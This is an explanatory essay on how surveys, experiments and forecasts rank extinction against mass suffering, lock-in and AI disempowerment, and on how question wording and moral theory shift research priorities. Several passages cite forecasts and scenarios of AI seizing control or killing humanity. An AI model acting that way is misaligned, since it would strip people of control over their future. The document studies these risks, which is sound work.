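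People who have been seriously ill may judge illness differently from people who have only imagined it. *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* asked COVID-19 patients, their relatives, health professionals and the public which outcomes mattered most. Patients and relatives gave death a score of 7.5 and respiratory failure 6.6, while the public gave them 8.3 and 8.2. The scores were for which outcomes clinical trials should measure, so they don't show that anyone thought respiratory failure was as bad as death, but they suggest that the public may see a smaller gap between the two.

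Doctors and nurses often say that some states are worse than death. Almost all participants in *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* said this about suffering that nobody can relieve. But *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* warns against taking the phrase literally. Someone who calls permanent unconsciousness "worse than death" may be expressing horror at the condition rather than judging that the patient should die.

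### From one life to a whole future

These studies give some reason to think that people would rank a sufficiently miserable future below extinction. Many people think a life can be worse than no further life, and a future could consist largely of such lives. Caviola and colleagues also found a close match between judgements about lives and populations. In the experiment on love and torture, the second group imagined that everyone has both feelings at different times. On average, they thought people would have to be happy 75% of the time, close to the first group's 76%.

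However, individuals may be inconsistent even when averages match. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) describes a poll of 1,090 people, recruited through social media, who answered several questions about suffering and oblivion. One was whether they would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their life working 16-hour days as a McDonald's cashier. Another compared a vast population of unhappy beings with a small utopia. Answers to the different questions were only weakly correlated, so a person's choice about their own life did little to predict their choice about a world.

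The poll also included a version of the standard gamble, which asked how sure people would have to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. If Heaven is worth 1 and oblivion 0, someone who needs a 90% chance of Heaven values Hell at −9. But 320 people required certainty, so no finite value for Hell fits their answers, and 69 would have accepted a certainty of Hell. Answers varied so widely that an average value for extreme suffering would represent almost no one's view.

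Choices about one's own life differ in some ways from choices about humanity's future. A patient who accepts four bad years for six good ones gets the benefit personally, while the miserable people in a mixed future gain nothing from the happiness of others. A patient who chooses death gives up the rest of an existing life, but most of the people affected by extinction would never exist. Patients can also change their minds, whereas people under a permanent regime might have no way out. Values from health economics can therefore show that a life is worse than nothing for the person living it, but not how many good lives would make up for it.

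### Choosing and rating

People can also reverse their ranking of options when they rate them one at a time instead of comparing them. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one (about $24 against $20), but those who saw both offered more for the longer one (about $27 against $19).

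Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. People start to weigh the number of entries once they can compare it with another dictionary's.

Population size is a similar feature. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds when they considered only one of the numbers. Someone who rates a permanent dictatorship on its own will probably also give about the same rating whether it rules a billion people or a trillion. Its size and duration should matter more when people compare it with extinction or a smaller dictatorship.

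By the same reasoning, comfortable disempowerment should look better when rated alone than when rated beside a future in which people are equally comfortable and govern themselves. Comfort is easy to picture, but the value of self-rule is harder to judge without an alternative. People rating extinction and mass suffering separately would probably put both near the bottom of the scale, which would hide any difference between them. A direct choice between the two would require people to say which is worse.

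Direct comparison isn't always more reliable. Mogensen describes an experiment in which 245 Americans compared 1,000 people in extreme misery with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less miserable, which raises average wellbeing. 35% leaned towards the larger population even though they said it would be bad to add such people when asked in general terms. The side-by-side format seems to have drawn attention to the average and away from the extra suffering. When two formats produce conflicting answers, we can't assume that either answer is the person's real view.

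### Dystopia, AI rule and extinction

No published experiment appears to ask people to compare all four outcomes directly. The closest study is the survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), which asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks such as the collapse of civilisation less likely but more harmful than economic or ethical risks.

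The list also included authoritarianism. Experts who rated its impact highly tended to rate the impact of catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation highly too, and this link was weaker among voters. This doesn't show which outcome either group thought was worse, because two ratings can rise and fall together even if one is always higher. An authoritarian government may also be temporary, so these ratings don't measure views on lock-in. The expert sample may be unusual, since the researchers contacted about 8,000 people to recruit it.

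*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) comes closer to covering the right outcomes. It asked 14,866 volunteers which of 12 futures they preferred. *AI aftermath scenarios* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) defines these futures, which include a surveillance state that permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence and a world in which humanity destroys itself by other means. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which the survey accompanied, also describes an AI that keeps some humans much as a zoo keeps animals. But we can't infer from a person's favourite future how they would rank the ones they reject. Someone who chooses a utopia could consider the surveillance state better or worse than extinction.

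Other studies measure whether people expect to lose control of AI, not how bad they think that would be. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants whether they agreed that humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Someone could agree because they fear this or because they look forward to it.

### An experiment with all four outcomes

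A better experiment would begin by describing each outcome in enough detail that all participants judged the same thing. The descriptions would cover how many people live, how well and for how long, whether they can ever regain control, and whether any AI systems that replace humanity have feelings. Lock-in would need at least two versions, one with tolerable lives and one with wretched lives.

The researchers would then randomly assign participants to different methods. One group would rate each outcome without seeing the others, and another would choose between the outcomes in all six pairs. This second group could also answer that neither outcome was better. If they did, the researchers would slightly improve one of the two and ask again to test for incomparability.

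A third group would face gambles modelled on the standard gamble, with extinction (valued at 0) in place of death and a good future (valued at 1) in place of full health. If a participant is indifferent between comfortable disempowerment and a gamble with a 60% chance of the good future and a 40% chance of extinction, disempowerment has a value of 0.6. For an outcome worse than extinction, the participant would compare certain extinction with a gamble between the good future and that outcome. Someone who needed a 90% chance of the good future to risk mass suffering would give mass suffering a value of −9. Questions about gambles with money or health could help separate these values from a general dislike of risk.

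Some participants would use more than one method, a few weeks apart, to show whether individuals reverse their own rankings or whether results differ only because each method was used by different people. Questions about likelihood and priority would come last, so that they don't affect judgements of badness. Participants would also explain what they had pictured, since someone who imagined a rebellion against the permanent regime would have ranked a different outcome from the one described.

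## How question wording changes expert surveys and opinion polls

Surveys of AI researchers and polls of the public have reached far more people than the experiments, but they provide only indirect evidence of how bad people think each outcome would be. Most measure how likely people think an outcome is or how much it worries them. Someone may worry less about extinction than about misinformation because they think extinction is very unlikely, even if they also think it would be far worse.

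*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserve. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a scenario was rated highly because it seemed disastrous, likely, or both. Surveys can still show whether people's concerns have a stable order. If a small change in wording alters that order, the answers can hardly reveal a settled ranking of outcomes.

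### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

In October 2023, Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

This wording combines two of the four outcomes, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think each one is. A researcher who gives extinction 4% and disempowerment 1% would answer 5%, as would one who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 4%. News coverage often left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

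AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey says the team wanted to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It acknowledges that researchers may have put only a small part of the 5% on literal extinction. Some of them wrote in other risks in the survey's comment space.

The words "similarly" and "severe" also make a question about likelihood depend on how bad the respondent thinks each outcome is. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that AI will take control and keep humans comfortable but powerless, and almost no chance of extinction. She should answer 30% if she thinks comfortable disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, but she can answer close to zero if she thinks it is tolerable. Two researchers with identical expectations could give very different probabilities because they rank the outcomes differently.

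The AI Impacts survey can't help to rank extinction against disempowerment, since respondents had to treat the two as comparable before they could answer. AI Impacts argues that the distinction between extinction and similarly bad outcomes is unimportant for many purposes, which is reasonable if the aim is only to learn whether researchers see a serious danger.

### Four wordings and a stable median

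AI Impacts tested how much the wording mattered by randomly giving each researcher one of three versions of the joined question. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| What researchers estimated | Median | Share who answered at least 10% |
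|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause either outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes either outcome | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust across these wordings. The version about control has the highest median, which is strange because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the broader event.

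The medians overstate the difference between the two groups. In one group, 47% of people answered 10% or more, so the median was below 10%, and it fell to 5% because people tend to choose round numbers. In the other group, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median was 10%. A gap of four percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, doubled the median.

The broader question produced the lowest share, although it should cover more outcomes. For example, a future of vast suffering would be extremely bad even if humans survived and stayed in control. The question also assumed that highly capable machines will exist, which should have raised the estimates, if anything. Dividing 100% among five effects may have lowered them by making researchers think about the good outcomes at the same time.

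Grace and colleagues suggest that the similar medians might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes researchers had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. But different sets of outcomes can have the same median probability, so the similarity is weak evidence about what the researchers pictured.

Other parts of the survey show that AI researchers are sensitive to wording. Researchers asked when machines will be able to do every task better than humans gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation, the forecast was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Answers to the question about tasks also depended on its form. Researchers who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% chose a date 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years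 implied a date 34 years away.

Critics object to how all the versions ask about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part because many questions took the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, partly because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. If asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible, all four figures could be too high even though they agree. Grace replies that at least one survey should be used to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

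AI Impacts has a better answer to the criticism that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%, so it is unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result. But it may also be that people simply write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

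The answers are also three years old, so they are poor evidence of what researchers expect now. AI Impacts ran a nearly identical survey in 2024, but published the survey's FAQ before the results.

### Closed lists and open questions

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

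The UCL figure doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts median, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a probability. Karanam presents the UCL figure as a corrective to media hype about existential risk, but a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, think it would be the worst event in history, and still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. If every researcher thought this way, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and nobody would mention existential risk in the UCL survey.

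Existential risk's low rank also depends on how the team divided the answers. It put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could belong to several. A combined category of that size would rank fourth, just behind misinformation, if the others stayed the same. Concerns about misuse would also rise if the team combined them, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

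Some answers about misuse may reflect fears of extinction. Few respondents gave specific examples, so "malicious use" could mean anything from fraud to an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. The UCL survey's response rate is another limitation. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

AI Impacts also used a closed list. It gave 1,345 researchers 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The table matches five of them with the closest UCL categories:

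| Concern | Rank on the closed list, by share who chose "extreme concern" | Share of answers to the open question |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 1st of 11 | 8.8% |
| Authoritarian control (closed) or concentrated power (open) | 3rd | 3.9% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools (closed) or malicious use (open) | 5th | 10.6% |
| A catastrophe caused by AI with badly set goals (closed) or existential risk (open) | 7th | 3.4% |
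| AI reducing the role of humans in decisions (closed) or disempowerment (open) | 10th | 1.0% |

Part of the ranking is the same in the closed and open surveys, with false information well above catastrophe and disempowerment below it. But malicious use moves from the middle of the closed list to the top of the open one. The two may not measure the same worry, because the closed item gave engineered viruses as an example while the open category covered any intentional harm. Concentrated power and existential risk are also too close in the open survey to rank with much confidence.

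Even within the closed list, the ranking depends on which levels of concern are counted. Dangerous groups rank fifth when only "extreme" concern is counted, but tie for third with authoritarian control, at 73%, when "substantial" concern is included. False information ranks first either way, with 86% on the broader count. Grace and colleagues report that, for each of the 11 scenarios, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

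The thirty-year limit also matters, because a researcher who expects AI to threaten humanity in the 2080s could correctly answer that the scenario deserves little concern before then. Neither survey shows that researchers think disempowerment is less bad than extinction. They may only think it is less likely, or they may have pictured something milder than a permanent loss of control.

### A wider definition of disaster

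Forecasters who disagree about extinction may disagree much less about other disasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The institute's research director discusses the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, six times the superforecasters' estimate of 1%. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' estimate of 9%.

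In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Their main question was about "existential catastrophe", which the study defined as extinction or an extreme collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

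The researchers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes. It included extinction, a fall of half in the human population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 |
| Any of the wider group by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | About 5 |
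| Any of the wider group within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | About 1.3 |

The wider definition explains most of the narrowing, and the longer period explains the rest. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the following centuries.

The two groups also ranked two outcomes in opposite orders of likelihood. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that human misuse of AI will cause a large drop in well-being. The sceptics gave 0.02% and 4% respectively. If a survey covered only extinction, the sceptics would look almost unconcerned, although they thought the drop in well-being more likely than the concerned group did.

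Forecasters can agree about the wider group of outcomes and still disagree about how bad the future will be. A temporary halving of the population and human extinction both fall in this group, though Parfit would have seen an enormous difference between them. The group also includes an average well-being of 3.9 out of 10, which need not mean that most lives are worse than not existing, so the forecasts can't be read as estimates of mass suffering.

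Neither definition of catastrophe covers a permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects numerous, prosperous and content, or comfortable disempowerment. Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, but some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

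Survey questions can also define a disaster by comparing it with a familiar one. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics. In it, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison sets a minimum severity without requiring extinction. But respondents may have had different nuclear wars in mind, and "plausible" could mean a chance of 1% or 50%.

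### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of question format comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Karger's team recruited several hundred people through Prolific. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

The team then surveyed the same people again and showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time, respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X".

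| Outcome by 2100 | First answer | Answer in odds, after examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, while a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. Someone who used these figures to set priorities would draw opposite conclusions from the two surveys, even though extinction would be equally bad in both cases.

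The ratio between the two risks changed much less. AI accounted for 40% of the total risk in the first survey and 50% in the second. The order of the two risks could hardly have reversed, because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI. Still, the result suggests that people may judge how risks compare more consistently than how large each one is.

The researchers changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In a follow-up, the team removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger points out that they could be bad at judging small probabilities or could be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, the examples seem to have influenced at least some answers. To separate the effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups that answer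 in either percentages or odds, with or without examples. New participants would be better than returning ones, who may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

AI Impacts doubts that this result undermines its own survey. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is not very convincing, because the public's median was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. Its stronger points are that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. At the time of the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

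The result also does not show that the lower figures are more accurate. Asking for percentages may push people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while showing them a list of rare events may push them towards tiny ones. Karger suggests testing formats on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting, and using whichever produces the most accurate estimates. That could improve forecasts of extinction, but it would not help measure how bad an outcome is, because there is no known answer to check against.

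### Polls of the public

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The words "could potentially" let people express concern about a threat they consider very unlikely. In the poll of voters that Jain described, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

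Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, which 52% chose, or autonomous AI agents doing so, which 33% chose. This question compares causes rather than outcomes. Terrorists could use AI to kill everyone, and autonomous agents could do much less damage, so the answers don't show whether people worry more about extinction or another outcome.

Answers to even simple questions about harm and benefit depend on the options offered. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. That survey offered a middle option, which 35% chose, while 39% expected a negative effect and 18% a positive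 one. A larger share of all respondents expected harm in the Quinnipiac poll, but among those who took a side, the share was 61%, compared with 68% in the Annenberg survey. The questions also differed in scope, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference.

Across two surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 specific areas, none of which involved extinction or loss of control. Respondents were most likely to expect a negative effect on personal privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). These three areas stay in the same order whether we rank them by the share expecting any negative effect, the share expecting a very negative effect, or the negative share minus the positive share.

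The order is less stable further down. Competition with China is eighth by the first method, tenth by the second and fifth by the third. Few people expected AI to have a positive effect on it, but 30% were unsure. Annenberg warns against treating the 13 areas as a single ranking, because it asked about some in the spring and others in the summer.

The 69% for privacy and the 73% for human survival don't show that Americans are about equally worried about both, because one question was about what people expect and the other was about what concerns them. Privacy might come first in a list that included extinction, or it might fall well behind.

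Polls about jobs show a similar difference between expecting an outcome and thinking it bad. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected a negative effect on employment. Some people may expect fewer jobs without thinking that is bad, although the samples and wording also differed.

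### Asking what should come first

A survey's questions about probability and priority can refer to different outcomes. The audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* asked about probability using AI Impacts' wording, which combines extinction and disempowerment. It asked about priority using a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that mentions only extinction. Someone who expected disempowerment but not extinction could give a high probability and disagree with the statement without contradicting themselves.

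The statement is that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority "alongside" other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, so people can agree with it without putting extinction first. It is much weaker than the statement Coleman and colleagues used, which made extinction the highest priority.

Researchers also distinguish between an important problem and one that deserves more work now. Grace and colleagues asked about the danger that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Asked about AI safety research as a whole, 70% wanted society to prioritize it more than it does now.

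People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what to prioritise. Many of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

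## How the ranking changes research priorities

An outcome's priority depends on how much others already spend on preventing it, as well as on its badness, its probability and how easily people can prevent it. A rough formula is:

priority = *p* × *b* × *t* ÷ *m*

Here *p* is the outcome's probability and *b* is its badness, measured as the value lost compared with a good future. Tractability, *t*, is the share of the risk that doubling spending would remove, and *m* is current spending. Dividing by *m* makes sense if every doubling removes about the same share, because an extra dollar then removes ten times as large a share of the risk in a field with a tenth of the money.

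Switching to another theory of population ethics changes *b*, but the new order affects priorities only if it outweighs differences in the other factors. In the worked example, extinction is worse than the good future by 10,012 on the total view, and lock-in is worse by 8,000. On the average view, the figures are 6.48 for extinction and 7.27 for lock-in. The order reverses, but on each view the two losses are similar in size. If extinction scored three times as high as lock-in on the other factors combined, preventing extinction would have 3.8 times the priority of preventing lock-in on the total view, and still 2.7 times on the average view.

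The choice of moral view can reverse the priority between preventing extinction and preventing limited mass suffering. Extinction is about 1.5 times as bad as limited mass suffering on the total view, but limited mass suffering is 125 times as bad as extinction under the simple procreation asymmetry. Even if extinction scored twenty times as high on the other factors, switching from the total view to the asymmetry would lower the priority of preventing extinction from 30 times that of preventing mass suffering to about a sixth of it.

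### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making sure it survives. The argument treats the expected value of the future as a product:

*EV* = *S* × *F*

*S* stands for "surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F* stands for "flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

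MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*. Raising *S* to 100% would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Raising *F* to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. For any other figures, the ratio is:

[*S* ÷ (1 − *S*)] ÷ [*F* ÷ (1 − *F*)]

Flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.9 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, and 9,801 if *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%. Someone who expects survivors to do very well, and puts *F* at 90% and *S* at 80%, gets a ratio of 0.44, so survival is the larger problem.

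An AI takeover that leads to an almost worthless future counts here as a failure to survive, even if some humans live through it. Mass suffering counts as a failure to flourish.

The result depends heavily on the value of mediocre futures. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction, and that survival has a 10% chance of leading to a near-best future (worth 1) and otherwise leads to a mediocre one (worth 0.01). The expected value of survival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, so the extinction risk reduces expected value by 0.0109. Each percentage point added to the chance of a near-best future adds 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0089. The extinction risk therefore reduces expected value by about as much as a fall in that chance from 10% to 8.8%.

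If mediocre futures are worth 0.5 instead of 0.01, the equivalent fall is 12.2 percentage points. The chance of a near-best future is only 10% to begin with, so the extinction risk is now worse than losing that chance entirely. Two people can therefore agree that near-best futures are best, mediocre ones second and extinction worst, and still have opposite priorities.

Theories of value disagree about how much mediocre futures are worth. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill discusses a future in which a huge population lives in peace and freedom for five billion years but never leaves the solar system. About 10<sup>22</sup> stars may be within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, this future achieves less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of what is possible. MacAskill finds that hard to accept. He also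 thinks it would be problematic to give up this future for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, as the total view recommends. If value has an upper limit, a pleasant future could already be close to the best possible, and survival would matter more.

Comfortable disempowerment shows a similar effect in the worked example. Both the total and average views rank it between extinction and the good future. It achieves 8% of the improvement from extinction to the good future on the total view, because few people live under it, and 40% on the average view. Moving from disempowerment to the good future is therefore worth eleven times as much as moving from extinction to disempowerment on the total view, but only 1.5 times as much on the average view.

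Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the average value of the future suggests. In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The expected value of *F* is therefore 10%. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe is 95% likely to live in the badly run world, because catastrophes are more likely there. Given that, the expected value of *F* is only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested.

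### Whether better futures are achievable

The main weakness of the argument, as MacAskill acknowledges, is tractability. A single country or foundation can reduce the risk from pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment or developing lamps that sterilise the air. Decisions about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other star systems require laws, and often international agreement. People alive today may oppose the best policy if it leaves them worse off. Work in a new field may also take years to produce results, and superintelligent AI could exist by then.

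Mogensen raised a deeper objection at the symposium, which was that extinction is permanent, while the effects of trying to change values or institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, or settlers could hold distant star systems that are much easier to defend than to attack. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought much about it.

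Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, shares the worry that effects wash out over time but points out that it also applies to preventing extinction. If people prevent extinction this decade but humanity dies out a few decades later, they have delayed extinction without changing the distant future. Preventing extinction has an enormous long-term effect only if the risk later falls and stays low.

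MacAskill and Trammell's most persuasive reply is the history of research on AI takeover. A decade ago, they doubted that anyone could do much about the problem, and there were few places to work on it. Researchers then came to understand it better and founded organisations that could use money and talent. This is a reason to explore a neglected field, but it is a single success, chosen because the field grew. To judge how often such exploration succeeds, we would need to know how many equally speculative fields made little progress.

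Their numbers are also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They estimate that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, which would make it 1,000 to 10,000 times as pressing before accounting for tractability. They also suggest that problems that seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100, so flourishing would still be at least ten times as pressing. Yet MacAskill is confident only that the two have similar priority. This caution is sensible because the estimates are guesses, and multiplying them compounds the errors.

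The estimate of neglect depends partly on how much people might eventually pay to survive. The US government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth more than $1 trillion. Tremlett objects that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to what governments would spend to prevent extinction, or to how neglected the problem will remain.

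### Four activities and two definitions

MacAskill's finer division for the 2025 debate replaced the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future with four activities:

- ensuring that there is a future for intelligent life from Earth at all
- making futures that humans control better
- making futures that AI controls better
- making it more likely that humans control the future

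The table shows how different kinds of work fit into these activities, and how they count in the debate under each definition of extinction:

| Purpose of the work | Activity | "Extinction" means no humans | "Extinction" means no intelligent life from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an AI from killing everyone and building its own civilisation | More human futures | Prevents extinction | Improves the future |
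| Stop an AI from taking control and keeping humans alive | More human futures | Improves the future | Improves the future |
| Stop an AI from killing everyone and then breaking down | A future at all | Prevents extinction | Prevents extinction |
| Give an AI better values in case it replaces humanity | Better AI futures | Neither | Improves the future |
| Stop a small group from using AI to seize power | Better human futures | Improves the future | Improves the future |

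Most alignment research aims to prevent the takeovers in the first two rows, so nearly all of it counted as improving the future under the debate's wider definition. If extinction means the loss of all humans, work to give a replacement AI better values fits neither side of the debate, because it does not save anyone and "we" do not survive to benefit.

Some voters disagreed in this way. In the comments Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread*, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention, but he voted against prioritising extinction because work on that risk mostly improves the future. William Kiely thought the definition departed too far from ordinary usage, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for prioritising extinction.

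MacAskill thinks total extinction is also unlikely. At the symposium, he put the chance of passing a point of no return towards extinction this century at 1% to 5%. In a 2026 reply to Hutchinson, he gave a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He thought it more than 50% likely that some event by then would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, but less likely that anyone could predict its effect. He also expects humans to survive most AI takeovers, because keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources.

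Someone who cares about the long-term future could consider an AI takeover that leaves most people alive worse than a pandemic that kills every human. In a comment under *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, one participant ranked misaligned AI takeover as worse than human extinction that spared other primates, which might develop another civilisation within 10 to 100 million years. The participant also ranked takeover as worse than the destruction of all life on Earth if aliens would later settle the same region of space, but as better if nobody would.

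### Reasons on each side of the 2025 debate

The debate, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, was about where the next talented person or unit of funding would do the most good. *Announcing* told participants to treat preventing extinction and improving the future as mutually exclusive, and to consider tractability. The voters were forum users who chose to take part, so their reasons are more useful than the balance of votes.

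Many supporters of preventing extinction argued that it was more tractable than improving the future in other ways. Buck, a participant in Tremlett's thread, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others argued that extinction is one of the few events with predictably permanent effects, and that preventing it attracts a broader coalition. Tremlett was uncomfortable with shaping the future in other ways, because visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today.

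A participant in *Discussion Thread* also argued that survival should come before improving the future, because dangerous technologies may be most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them. But the same participant noted that superintelligence might lock in humanity's values during that early period, which weakens the argument. Another supporter of work on extinction worried that improving the future could become a contest between moral views, in which utilitarians might secure 5% more of the universe for their aims by leaving everyone else with 5% less.

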